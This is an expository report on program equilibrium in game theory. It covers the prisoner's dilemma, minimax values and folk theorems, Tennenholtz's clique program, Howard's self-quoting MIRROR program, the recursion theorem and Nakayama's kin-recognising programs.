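# Program equilibrium: the original model, its folk theorem and its forerunners

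## The prisoner's dilemma, equilibrium and folk theorems

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what several people choose. It applies to games in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action for its author. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz defined the concept and proved that it allows mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, where standard theory predicts that both players will defect. He also noted that his more general result closely resembles the folk theorems, a family of results about games that the same people play repeatedly.

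### The prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. The number measures how much the player wants the resulting outcome, for whatever reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that outcomes can include feeling guilty as well as winning money. The payoffs therefore already include a player's moral concerns, which can't be counted again as a separate reason to choose a strategy.

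Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, a US military research institute, came up with the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of a prosecutor who holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each the same deal. A suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them on a minor charge.

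A gentler story, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), fits the payoffs below exactly. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Say that each values the cap they have at 1, the other's cap at 2, and the pair at 3. Each must decide, without seeing what the other does, whether to hand over their own cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). Calling the two players Row and Column, and writing Row's payoff first:

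| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row should therefore defect in either case. Game theorists say that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The same is true for Column. Row can reach this conclusion without knowing Column's payoffs, guessing what Column will do, or even believing that Column is rational.

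So both defect and each gets 1, although both could have had 2. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Talking beforehand does not lead them to cooperate, because a promise does not change the payoffs and each player still gains 1 by breaking it. A contract that a court would enforce could lead them to cooperate by changing the game.

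### Mixed strategies and Nash equilibrium

Cooperating and defecting are *pure strategies*. A player can also randomise, for instance by tossing a coin and cooperating on heads, and a probability distribution over pure strategies is a *mixed strategy*. Players compare mixed strategies by their *expected payoff*, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. (This requires the payoffs to measure how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another. A bare ranking will not do.) If Row cooperates with probability p and Column with probability q, and they randomise independently, Row's expected payoff is

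2pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 2q.

On the right-hand side, as in the story of the caps, Row's cooperation lowers Row's payoff by 1 and Column's cooperation raises it by 2. Row controls only p, so Row's best choice is p = 0 whatever q is.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium if the players may randomise. He also noted that no equilibrium can involve a dominated strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection dominates every other strategy, pure or mixed, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The second of the six small games Nash used to illustrate his definitions is a prisoner's dilemma. He recorded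 mutual defection as its solution and did not remark on anything odd about it.

Equilibrium is only a test of stability. Suppose two hunters can hunt a stag together or a hare alone. Each gets 2 if both hunt the stag, anyone who hunts hare gets 1, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, since neither hunter gains by switching to stag alone. The first is better for both, but the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect it over the second. This is a minor problem in the stag hunt and a much larger one for folk theorems, which tend to produce very many equilibria.

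### The minimax value

Folk theorems run on threats, so it matters how much a threat can hurt. Player i's *minimax value*, written v_i, is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold i when i responds as well as possible:

v_i = min over s of [ max over a of u_i(a, s) ].

Here u_i is player i's payoff, a is one of i's actions, and s is a choice of mixed strategies by everyone else. For any given s, player i picks the action with the highest expected payoff. The others, knowing that i will do this, pick the s that minimizes that payoff. Player i knows the probabilities in s but not which actions the others will end up playing.

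In the prisoner's dilemma, if Column cooperates with probability q, Row's best reply is to defect, which gives Row an expected payoff of 1 + 2q. Column minimizes this by always defecting (q = 0), so defection is the harshest punishment available and Row's minimax value is 1. By symmetry, Column's minimax value is also 1.

In some other games, the harshest punishment requires randomising. In matching pennies, Row and Column each show one side of a coin. Row wins 1 from Column if the sides match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. If Column tries to punish Row by always showing the same side, Row can show that side too and win 1, the most that anyone can win in this game. If Column instead shows heads with probability q, Row expects 2q − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails, and will choose whichever is larger. Both are zero at q = ½, and one of them is positive at any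 other q. So Row's minimax value is 0, and Column can hold Row to it only by tossing a fair coin. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, uses the same comparison, 1 without randomising and 0 with it, to show why the definition of the minimax value has to let punishers use mixed strategies.

With three or more players, two players punishing a third might coordinate using a random signal that the third cannot see. This can push the third player's payoff lower than the punishers could by randomising independently. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, mention this possibility and set it aside, as most of the literature does. The minimax value as defined here assumes that punishers randomise independently.

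The minimax value is also a floor. No Nash equilibrium can give player i less than v_i, because i could switch to a best reply against whatever the others are doing, and a best reply always pays at least v_i. A payoff profile, meaning a list with one payoff for each player, is *individually rational* if it gives everyone at least their minimax value. (Fudenberg and Maskin reserve the phrase for profiles that give everyone strictly more, and the difference matters only at the edges.)

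### What patience can sustain

Suppose now that Row and Column play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each sees what the other did in earlier rounds, and after every round they play another with probability δ. A strategy for this repeated game is a plan that can depend on earlier rounds. One such plan is to cooperate until the other player defects, and then to defect forever.

If both players follow this plan, each gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 3 at once and at most 1 per round after that, for an expected total of at most 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever δ is ½ or more. At δ = ½ both totals are 4, and at δ = 0.9 the totals are 20 for cooperating and 12 for defecting. Nash noticed this very early, in comments on a draft of Flood's report about the hundred-round experiment, where he described the plan and observed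 that it forms an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end.

The folk theorem applies to repeated games in general, not just the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem, so called because game theorists knew it for years before anyone published it, holds that if players are patient enough, any *feasible* payoff profile that gives each of them more than their minimax value can be the average outcome of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. A payoff profile is feasible if some way of playing the game produces it. In a repeated game the players can take turns or follow a public coin toss, so any weighted average of the entries in the payoff table is feasible. Fudenberg and Maskin give the classical proof in a few lines. Everyone follows a pattern of play that yields the desired payoffs. If one player departs from it, all the others hold that player to the minimax value from then on. The departure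 may bring a gain for one round, but a patient player loses more in the later rounds.

The same argument also supports outcomes other than mutual cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the feasible and individually rational payoffs fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1), and much of that region is very unfair. For example, Row might always cooperate while Column defects in two rounds out of every five, so that Row averages 1.2 and Column 2.4. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever and get 1 each. With δ close enough to 1, this is an equilibrium, because Row, though exploited, cannot gain by deviating. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that it will happen.

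Players also might not carry out the punishments. Holding down another player's payoff can hurt the punisher more than the victim, which makes the threat hard to believe. The short proof doesn't address this problem because Nash equilibrium doesn't require threats to be credible. Fudenberg and Maskin's own contribution was largely to solve the problem by constructing equilibria in which punishing is worthwhile at every stage, for any two-player game and for most games with more players. This isn't needed in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is the best reply to someone who is going to defect anyway.

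### One round

All of this needs an open-ended future. Suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. The tenth is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with nothing after it, so both defect. In the ninth they know that they will both defect in the tenth whatever happens now, so there is no reason to hold back in the ninth either, and the reasoning runs back to the first round. With a known last round, constant defection is the only thing that happens in any equilibrium. (Real people are less tidy. In long series of known length they tend to behave much as they do in series without a fixed end, except in the last few rounds.)

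A game played once is the extreme case, with δ = 0. The comparison above is then between 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, and there is no later round in which to punish a defection. "Cooperate as long as the other player does" is a strategy in the repeated game but not in the single game, where a strategy is an action or a lottery over actions, and Row has to choose one before learning anything about Column's choice. Row can announce an intention to match whatever Column does, but the game has no move for doing so.

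Letting one player move second does not produce cooperation, as David Hume explained in the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of two neighbouring farmers. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow, and both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. The farmer who goes second can see whether the first has helped, and can respond accordingly. But under the payoffs in the table above, a second farmer who has already received help gets 2 by returning it and 3 by staying at home. The first farmer can work this out, expects 0 from helping and 1 from not helping, and stays at home too, so both lose their harvests.

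Hume's farmers can respond to each other but have no reason to respond in kind, and players who move simultaneously cannot respond at all. Repetition solves both problems, because each later round lets a player respond to what the other did, and the rounds after it give the player a reason to do so. Tennenholtz proposed that programs able to read one another could replace repetition. People had worked for decades before him on the more general problem of what else could make each player's behaviour depend on the other's when they meet only once and no court will enforce their promises.

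## The program game and the program that cooperates with its copies

Tennenholtz was thinking of internet commerce, where people were beginning to let software act for them. On eBay, for instance, a bidder could instruct a simple proxy to place bids. Economists had already adapted their theories to the structure of computer networks, but Tennenholtz thought they had made little use of the fact that the participants were now programs, and that programs running on the same computer can read each other's code.

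In his example, two programmers share a computer, and each has to decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Opening the space is cooperation and keeping it closed is defection, and the outcomes rank as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### How the game works

Any ordinary one-shot game, such as this one, can serve as the *base game* of a *program game*. The players agree on a programming language, and each writes and submits a program without having seen anyone else's. A computer runs the programs and gives each one access to the texts of all the others. Every program ends by selecting an action in the base game or a probability distribution over actions. The actions take effect together, and the players receive the base game's payoffs for that combination.

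The players have no more information when they make their choices than in the original game, because only their programs receive each other's code as input. The computer only runs the programs. Game theorists had already studied devices that help players communicate and coordinate, but here any coordination has to come from the programs the players wrote.

Tennenholtz used a very small language for his proofs. Its programs can store a value, compare two things, branch with IF, THEN and ELSE, and choose an action with DO. There are no loops, so every program ends (he has a separate rule for faulty ones). In the prisoner's dilemma, DO(x, y) means "cooperate with probability x and defect with probability y". The simplest programs are DO(1, 0), which always cooperates, and DO(0, 1), which always defects. These are *constant programs*, which ignore the other player's text. If the language contained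 only constant programs, the program game would be the same as the base game.

### Instructions that are also text

The program game is different because a program has two uses. It is a set of instructions for a machine, and it is also a file that the program itself or other programs can read and compare with other files. Tennenholtz credits this idea to John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, who described the design of an electronic computer called EDVAC in a 1945 report.

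Haigh, Priestley and Rope, however, point out in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that the word "program" never appears in the report. Von Neumann wrote of "code", and he tentatively suggested that code and data might share one memory. He expected the data to need an enormous memory and the code to need very little, so using a single mechanism for both would make the machine simpler. John Mauchly, who had helped to design EDVAC's predecessor, came closer to Tennenholtz's point in 1947, when he explained that a machine that stores instructions in the same way as numbers can use one set of instructions to modify another.

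The game theory depends on all the texts being fixed before any program runs. Row's program can respond to Column's text, although Row still cannot respond to Column's action.

### Program equilibrium

Suppose that n players submit the programs p_1, …, p_n. Running them produces an action for each player, or a probability for each combination of actions, and so an expected payoff U_i(p_1, …, p_n) for each player i. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if, for every player i and every other program p′_i that i could have submitted,

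U_i(p_1, …, p′_i, …, p_n) ≤ U_i(p_1, …, p_n).

This is Nash equilibrium applied to the program game. The condition is well defined only if we know which other programs a player could have submitted, so Tennenholtz included a formal grammar for his language in an appendix, although he thought the details of the syntax unimportant.

The familiar definition hides one change. If Row submits a different program, Column's program stays the same, but Column's *action* may not. The notation of Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, makes this easy to see. They write run(π‖π′) for the action that program π chooses when its input is program π′. With two players, the resulting pair of actions is

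( run(p_1‖p_2), run(p_2‖p_1) ).

Row's program p_1 appears in both entries, so by changing it Row can change what both players do.

### The clique program

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma takes three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1, 0);
ELSE DO(0, 1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 stand for the texts that players 1 and 2 submitted. The computer supplies both texts, so the program needs no copy of itself, though it could also work without this help. The program cooperates if the texts match character for character and defects otherwise. Several later writers call it CliqueBot, but this report uses the name *clique program*. The idea predates 2004. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, traces it through McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998.

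Tennenholtz's Theorem 1 states that the one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. To prove it, suppose that both submit the clique program. The texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. Now let Row submit any other text while Column keeps the clique program. The texts no longer match, so Column's program defects. If Row's new program cooperates with probability x, Row's expected payoff is

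0·x + 1·(1 − x) = 1 − x,

which is at most 1. Row has therefore lost at least 1 by switching. The same reasoning applies to Column, so neither player can gain by changing programs.

The proof doesn't depend on how Row's new program works. Whether it is a single line or a sophisticated piece of software, its text is different, so Column's program defects against it. The proof also doesn't use the payoff of 3 for exploiting a cooperator, because a player who deviates never receives it. In the repeated game, a defector gets that payoff for one round before the punishment starts, so its size matters. If it were 300 instead of 3, cooperating until the other player defects would be stable only if the chance of another round were at least 298/299, up from ½. In the program game, the same change would make no difference, because the punishment comes at the same time as the deviation.

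Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, says that the clique program gives the opponent an incentive to *be* the clique program, and so to cooperate. This is an incentive to submit that program, and mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium of the base game.

### Three programs

The table below gives the payoffs when each player chooses between always cooperating, always defecting and the clique program. Row's payoff comes first.

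| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Clique** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left are the original prisoner's dilemma. The clique program behaves like always-defect except when it meets its own copy, so it defects against always-cooperate and gets a payoff of 3.

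The theorem shows that two clique programs, which cooperate with each other, are in equilibrium, but mutual defection is still possible because two always-defect programs are also in equilibrium. If Column's program defects whatever it reads, Row can't earn more than 1 with any program. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises remains an equilibrium when the players submit the corresponding constant programs.

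A clique program against always-defect is not an equilibrium, even though each player again gets 1, because the player who submitted always-defect could have received 2 by submitting the clique program. Always-cooperate isn't part of any equilibrium in the table. The other player would do best to submit one of the other two programs and get 3, and the player who submitted always-cooperate, left with 0, would then want to switch.

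When both players use the clique program, a player who changes the text in any way lowers their own payoff by at least 1. When both always defect, either could switch to the clique program and still get 1. Tennenholtz's definition counts both pairs as equilibria because it requires only that nobody gain by switching. Critch's wording is stricter and requires any replacement to *lower* the player's payoff, so only the clique pair would qualify.

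This also makes the choice between the two equilibria easier than in the stag hunt, at least when there are only these three programs. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets less than one who settles for a hare, but a player who submits the clique program against always-defect gets 1, just as another defector would. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls the program unexploitable because it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Row can therefore submit it without trusting Column. To cooperate, though, both players must submit exactly the same text. Two programs that follow the same rule but differ by one space will defect against each other, and nothing in the model explains how the players settle on one version.

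### What happens to the dominance argument

An obvious objection is that there is no reason to read Column's text. Row gets more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever Column's program does, so Row could just submit a program that always defects.

Howard (1988) raised this objection himself in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and answered it with an imaginary tournament, using the same payoffs as here. Five players enter always-defect, five enter the clique program (which he called MIRROR), and everyone plays everyone else once. An always-defect player gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR player also gets 1 from each of its five games against defectors, but it gets 2 from each of its four games against other MIRRORs, for a total of 13.

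The tournament shows that the objection fails. The dominance argument compares Row's two actions while holding Column's *action* fixed. That comparison is still correct, but when Row considers a different program in the program game, Column's *program* stays fixed and its action can change. If both have submitted the clique program and Row switches to always-defect, Column's program reads the new text and defects, so Row's payoff falls from 2 to 1. Row's payoff would rise to 3 only if Column still cooperated. For that, Row would need a program that had exactly the text of the clique program and yet defected against it, and no such program exists.

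Duclaux and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. If each player can always make their program act differently without changing what the other player's program observes, then the equilibria of the program game (leaving aside those in which players randomise) lead to the same outcomes as those of the base game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In the extreme case, the programs observe nothing, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action. Handing the decision to a program therefore doesn't enable cooperation by itself. Cooperation becomes possible because a player who wants to act differently has to submit a visibly different text.

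Among the three programs in the table, the clique program dominates always-defect, because it never does worse and does better against its own copy. This depends on having only three programs to choose from. Howard describes programs that carry the full text of another program in order to recognise it. In a language that allows this, Column could submit a program that cooperates with the text of always-defect and defects against everything else. Against that program, always-defect earns 3 and the clique program earns 1. The same construction works for any two different texts. If Column's program cooperates with one of them and with nothing else, Row gets at least 2 by submitting that text and at most 1 by submitting the other. So no program dominates any other, and Row's best choice depends on Column's program, which Row doesn't know when choosing.

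### "I will cooperate if you will"

Philosophers and game theorists discussed conditional moves long before 2004, but such moves may fail to determine what the players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which Tennenholtz cites for this earlier work, gives two examples. If both players adopt the rule "do the same as the other", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy it, and the rule doesn't determine which one occurs. If one player imitates and the other does the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. A conditional move may also be no more than an intention that the other player can see, and it is unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out that intention when the player would do better by ignoring it.

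The philosopher Peter Danielson had already addressed some of this by treating a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player. His players were programs that could read and execute one another. But two programs that each try to compute the other's move before choosing their own can run forever without choosing.

Tennenholtz claimed to add "semantics grounded in programming languages" for instructions such as "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". In his language, any set of permitted programs produces a definite result. The clique program avoids circularity because its condition depends on the other program's text, which already exists, rather than on an action that program has yet to choose. The rest of his paper extends the method to games with any number of players.

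The claim is fair up to a point, but the clique program implements a narrower condition than the sentence expresses. It cooperates only if the other player has submitted exactly the same text, which would be a rather odd promise between people. Somebody who promises to cooperate if you will should presumably cooperate with a player who always cooperates, but the clique program defects against that player.

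## How a program recognises its own text

The three-line clique program works because the computer gives it both its own text and the other program's. For games with more players, Tennenholtz's language has the term MY PROGRAM, which stands for the text of whichever program it appears in. The language needs such terms because its variables hold only actions and it has no command for quoting or joining pieces of text. Without them, a program would have no copy of its own text to compare with the other program's.

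Most programming languages can handle text, and in those the built-in term is only a convenience. Oesterheld notes that the same results hold if each program receives only the other player's text. The program must then contain enough of itself to recognise a copy. It can't simply contain its own full text, because the instructions for using that text would make the program longer than the text it contains. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, calls the existence of a self-recognising program "not a trivial fact".

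In a repeated game, a program can also try to recognise its twin by watching how the opponent plays. Howard mentions a program by J. Graaskamp, entered in one of Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, that tried to do this from the first 56 moves. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) reports that self-recognition also emerges when strategies for the repeated game evolve. A single-round game has no earlier moves to watch, so the program has to use the opponent's text.

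### Instructions followed by their own quotation

Howard wanted a precise model of an older argument for cooperation, that equally rational players in the same position will choose alike. For this he needed a program that could recognise its own type, and he wrote one in plain English. The version below is shorter than his and has the prisoner's dilemma built in:

> Check that the other text consists of the passage quoted below, followed by the same passage in quotation marks. If it does, cooperate. Otherwise, defect. The passage is: "Check that the other text consists of the passage quoted below, followed by the same passage in quotation marks. If it does, cooperate. Otherwise, defect. The passage is:"

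If A is everything before the first quotation mark, the whole program is A followed by A in quotation marks. The program takes the quoted passage, A, and checks that the other program's text is also A followed by A in quotation marks. Only an exact copy of the program passes this test.

This isn't circular, because the quotation contains only A, the program's instructions. The program reconstructs its full text by using the quotation twice, once to produce the instructions and once to produce the quotation itself.

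Suppose somebody tries to cheat by changing "cooperate" to "defect" in both halves. The altered text is still a passage followed by its own quotation, but it fails the test because the original program compares it with the original passage.

Howard's appendix does the same thing in 37 lines of BASIC. Lines 10 to 180 are instructions, lines 190 to 360 repeat those 18 instructions with the word DATA in front of each, and line 370 is END. BASIC doesn't execute a DATA line but stores its contents for the program to fetch with the command READ, so DATA acts as quotation marks.

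The program works out what each line of the other player's listing should be and checks them one by one. Its own line 20, for example, is `FOR part = 1 TO 2`, and line 200 is the same instruction stored as data. On the first pass, the program fetches the stored instruction, puts the number 20 in front, and compares the result with the second line of the other listing. After 18 lines it returns to the beginning of the data, now adding the word DATA as well as the number, so the same stored instruction produces line 200. Finally it checks for END. It prints "Different Program" and stops at the first mismatch, or prints "Same Program" if there is none. Replacing the two messages with defection and cooperation gives MIRROR, his version of the clique program.

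R. P. McAfee of the University of Western Ontario had independently established this result before Howard and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard learned of this as his own paper was about to go to press and added a note to say so.

### Quines and diagonalisation

The English algorithm would produce its own text if it began "Write out the passage quoted below" and left out the rest of the test. Programmers call a program that does this a *quine*. Douglas Hofstadter named it after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who wrote a sentence that refers to itself without the words "this sentence": "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. A program that can print its own text can also compare that text with another.

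Logicians call the underlying method *diagonalisation*. It can be pictured as a table with a row and a column for every passage of text, where each cell contains the row's passage followed by the column's passage in quotation marks. In the cells along the diagonal, each passage is followed by its own quotation. Howard's program is in row A, column A.

The general result is the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, states it informally: a program can have access to its own description. To make this exact, give every program a Gödel code, a whole number that stands for its text, and write φ_e(y) for the output of program e when its input is the number y. In the form that Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses, the theorem holds that for every computable function f of two numbers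 there is a program e such that

φ_e(y) = f(e, y) for every y.

Let f(x, y) be "cooperate" if x = y and "defect" otherwise. A machine can compare two numbers, so f is computable, and the theorem supplies a program e that cooperates if the other player's code is e and defects otherwise. The proof works in any language powerful enough to express all computations. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use the corresponding result in logic, the diagonal lemma, to obtain a formula of arithmetic that does the same.

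### A population of copies

MIRROR's 13-to-9 lead in Howard's tournament came entirely from games between two MIRROR players, so the lead grows as more of them play. A single MIRROR player among defectors scores the same as they do, and two or more score higher.

Howard also considered a population in which everybody already uses MIRROR and a small group arrives with some other program. He took the payoffs to measure reproductive success, and concluded that the newcomers would die out after a few generations. No newcomer can get more than 1 from a game against MIRROR, and among themselves the newcomers can average at most 2. If k newcomers manage that in a population of n, the totals are

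2n − k − 2 for a MIRROR player and n + k − 2 for a newcomer,

so MIRROR stays ahead as long as the newcomers are fewer than half. With 10 newcomers in a population of 100, the totals are 188 and 108.

Biologists call a strategy that can resist small invasions in this way *evolutionarily stable*. But the same calculation applies to a second version of MIRROR with slightly different text. Whichever version has a majority can keep the other out, even though everyone would do equally well if they all used the other one.

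### One extra space

A programmer can easily make a second version of Howard's program by inserting extra spaces in one of its lines and making the same change in the matching DATA line. The new program recognises its own copies but not copies of the original. Howard remarked that cooperation within groups but not between them, on the basis of minute differences, "is scarcely unknown in the real world".

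The losses can be large. Ten players who all use one version score 18 each. They score 13 each if they split into two groups of five with different versions, and 10 each if they split into five pairs. With ten different versions, each player scores 9, the same as if all of them had submitted always-defect. Barasz and colleagues describe such a population as close to all-out war between incompatible cliques.

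One remedy is to give the program a list of approved texts. Barasz and colleagues consider this a patch, because somebody must decide in advance which programs belong on the list and make sure they will cooperate in return. Two programs also cannot each contain the other's full text, because each would have to be longer than the other.

The quotation method gets round this. Howard observed that his algorithm could easily be modified to produce two different programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other although neither recognises a copy of itself. One way to do this is to start one program with the letter P and the other with Q, and give them the same instructions and the same quotation after that. Each program works out the rest of the text from its quotation, puts the *other* letter in front, and compares the result with the text it has received. P and Q are in equilibrium for the same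 reason as two clique programs. (Economists later used Gödel codes in a similar way to write contracts that refer to one another.)

Howard also suggested comparing less of the text. A more sophisticated program could find the subroutine the other program uses to play the prisoner's dilemma and compare only that subroutine with its own. The two programs could then differ in everything else, but an extra space in one subroutine would still make the comparison fail.

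Comparing only a subroutine also makes cheating possible. The check must establish that the other program uses the subroutine, because a program could include a copy, never run it, and defect. Biologists have discussed a similar problem with the green-beard effect, in which one gene gives its carriers both a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and a tendency to help others with the same label. A mutant that has the label but not the tendency gets help without giving any. In Howard's model the label is the gene itself, so no program can have one without the other, but this protection depends on how thorough the comparison is.

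### Recognising kin

No program can tell in general whether another program behaves exactly as it does. Rice's theorem, a standard result about computation, rules out any method that decides, for every program, whether it gives the same outputs as a particular program on all inputs. A program therefore cannot use this test to decide when to cooperate, though it would perhaps be ideal to do so and ignore the wording of the other text.

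Nakayama therefore settles for a narrower relation that a machine can check. Each program has a family of descendants that behave as it does, such as those made by adding instructions with no effect. With two kinds of such instruction, there are 2ⁿ ways to add n of them. Two programs are *kin* if they have a common ancestor.

Nakayama makes three assumptions about these families:

- a machine can check whether a program belongs to a given family;
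- a descendant's code number is never smaller than its ancestor's;
- if two families overlap, one of them contains the other.

The second assumption keeps the search for a common ancestor finite, because the ancestor's code can be no larger than the smaller of the two programs' codes. The third assumption ensures that two programs are kin to each other if both are kin to another program. The recursion theorem gives a program that cooperates with its kin and defects against all other programs. All of its kin follow the same rule, so they form a group, usually infinite, whose members cooperate with one another. Nakayama shows that such a group is also evolutionarily stable.

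Extra spaces no longer have to matter, because an added space can count as a useless instruction. In practice, deleting the spaces from both texts before comparing them would solve that problem. But the players still have to agree on what makes two programs related, and programs from different families still defect against each other. Rice's theorem also rules out a program that recognises the members of every such family.

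Nakayama's approach also implies that a program can exploit another that behaves identically. Let X be the original clique program, and let Z be a program that contains the full text of X and cooperates only with that text. X and Z give the same output for every input, since both cooperate on reading X and defect on reading anything else. When they meet, however, X reads Z and defects, while Z reads X and cooperates, so X gets 3 and Z gets 0. Two copies of Z defect against each other. Nakayama proves that every kin-recognising program has at least one counterpart like Z, which behaves identically but is not kin, and which all the kin exploit. This is because a machine can decide which programs are kin but not which programs behave identically, so the two groups can't be the same.

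Later writers gave up comparing texts. Barasz and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and two such programs can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Oesterheld compares four programs designed to be robust in this way. Some rely on proofs, and one runs the opponent's program. With suitable settings, all four cooperate with one another, but none achieves cooperation with the clique program.

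### Are two copies one player?

Howard anticipated the objection that two players with the same program are effectively one individual, so no real prisoner's dilemma takes place. In the program game, this objection confuses the players with their programs. Row and Column are still opponents, as two people using the same chess program would be, because each chose a text, could have chosen another, and receives a separate payoff.

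Howard's own reply relies on the version that compares only subroutines. Copies of this version could differ in everything except how they play the prisoner's dilemma, and could even keep different records of past games, as long as they didn't use those records when playing. He thought the copies were separate individuals, as twins are. The programs P and Q are a more direct example, since each cooperates only with a program whose text differs from its own.

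The cooperation also does not depend on shared interests, as it can among relatives. If two players cared equally about both payoffs, each would value an outcome at the sum of the two: 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 if only one cooperated, and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma. Two players who submit MIRROR keep their original payoffs, and each would still prefer the 3 from defecting against a cooperator to the 2 from mutual cooperation.

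## The folk theorem and its punishment program

When two clique programs meet, both players do the same thing and get the same payoff. In many other agreements, the players have different jobs, one of them gets a better deal, or there are more than two of them. Tennenholtz's Theorem 2 covers all these cases. It states that, for a given game, "any individually rational strategy profile of it is played in some program equilibrium".

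A strategy profile here gives each player a mixed strategy, and the players randomise independently. The profile is individually rational if each player i expects at least the minimax value v_i. Tennenholtz concludes that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. His proof constructs a program equilibrium for each individually rational profile. The converse, that no program equilibrium gives any player less than their minimax value, needs a separate argument.

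Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, give two reasons for calling a similar result about conditional commitments a folk theorem. Its equilibria have the same payoffs as those of the repeated game, and many authors already knew results of this kind in other settings. Tennenholtz's theorem fits the first reason less well, because players who randomise independently can't produce every payoff that players who take turns can.

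### One text, different actions

Each program checks whether the others' texts match its own, so all the players have to submit the same text even if they have agreed to take different actions. Tennenholtz therefore puts every player's instructions into the shared text and has each program look up its own.

The instructions form a table with a row and a column for every player. The entry X(i, j) is what player j does if player i has submitted some other text. Row i contains mixed strategies for the other players that together hold player i to v_i. If several combinations do this, any of them can be used. Row i needs no punishment instruction for player i, who is running a different program in that case, so Tennenholtz uses the diagonal entry X(i, i) for player i's part in the agreement. With n players, there are n entries for the agreement and n(n − 1) for punishments.

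Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma Row is always to cooperate and Column is to cooperate with probability 3/4. Row is player 1 and Column is player 2. Without some empty ELSE branches, the program is:

```
X(1, 2) := (0, 1);
X(2, 1) := (0, 1);
X(1, 1) := (1, 0);
X(2, 2) := (3/4, 1/4);
IF MY INDEX ≠ 1 THEN
    IF P1 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN {DO(X(1, MY INDEX)); STOP;}
IF MY INDEX ≠ 2 THEN
    IF P2 ≠ MY PROGRAM THEN {DO(X(2, MY INDEX)); STOP;}
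DO(X(MY INDEX, MY INDEX));
STOP;
```

MY INDEX stands for the number of the player who submitted the program. The computer supplies it when it runs the program, so Row's and Column's files are identical.

When the computer runs Column's copy, MY INDEX is 2. The first test compares Row's text with the program's own. If they differ, the program carries out X(1, 2), which is to defect, and stops. If they match, it skips the second test, which concerns Column itself, and reaches the default line. There it carries out X(2, 2) and cooperates with probability 3/4. Row's copy skips the first test, checks Column's text in the second, and if all is well carries out X(1, 1). (The skipping is only for tidiness, since a text always matches itself.)

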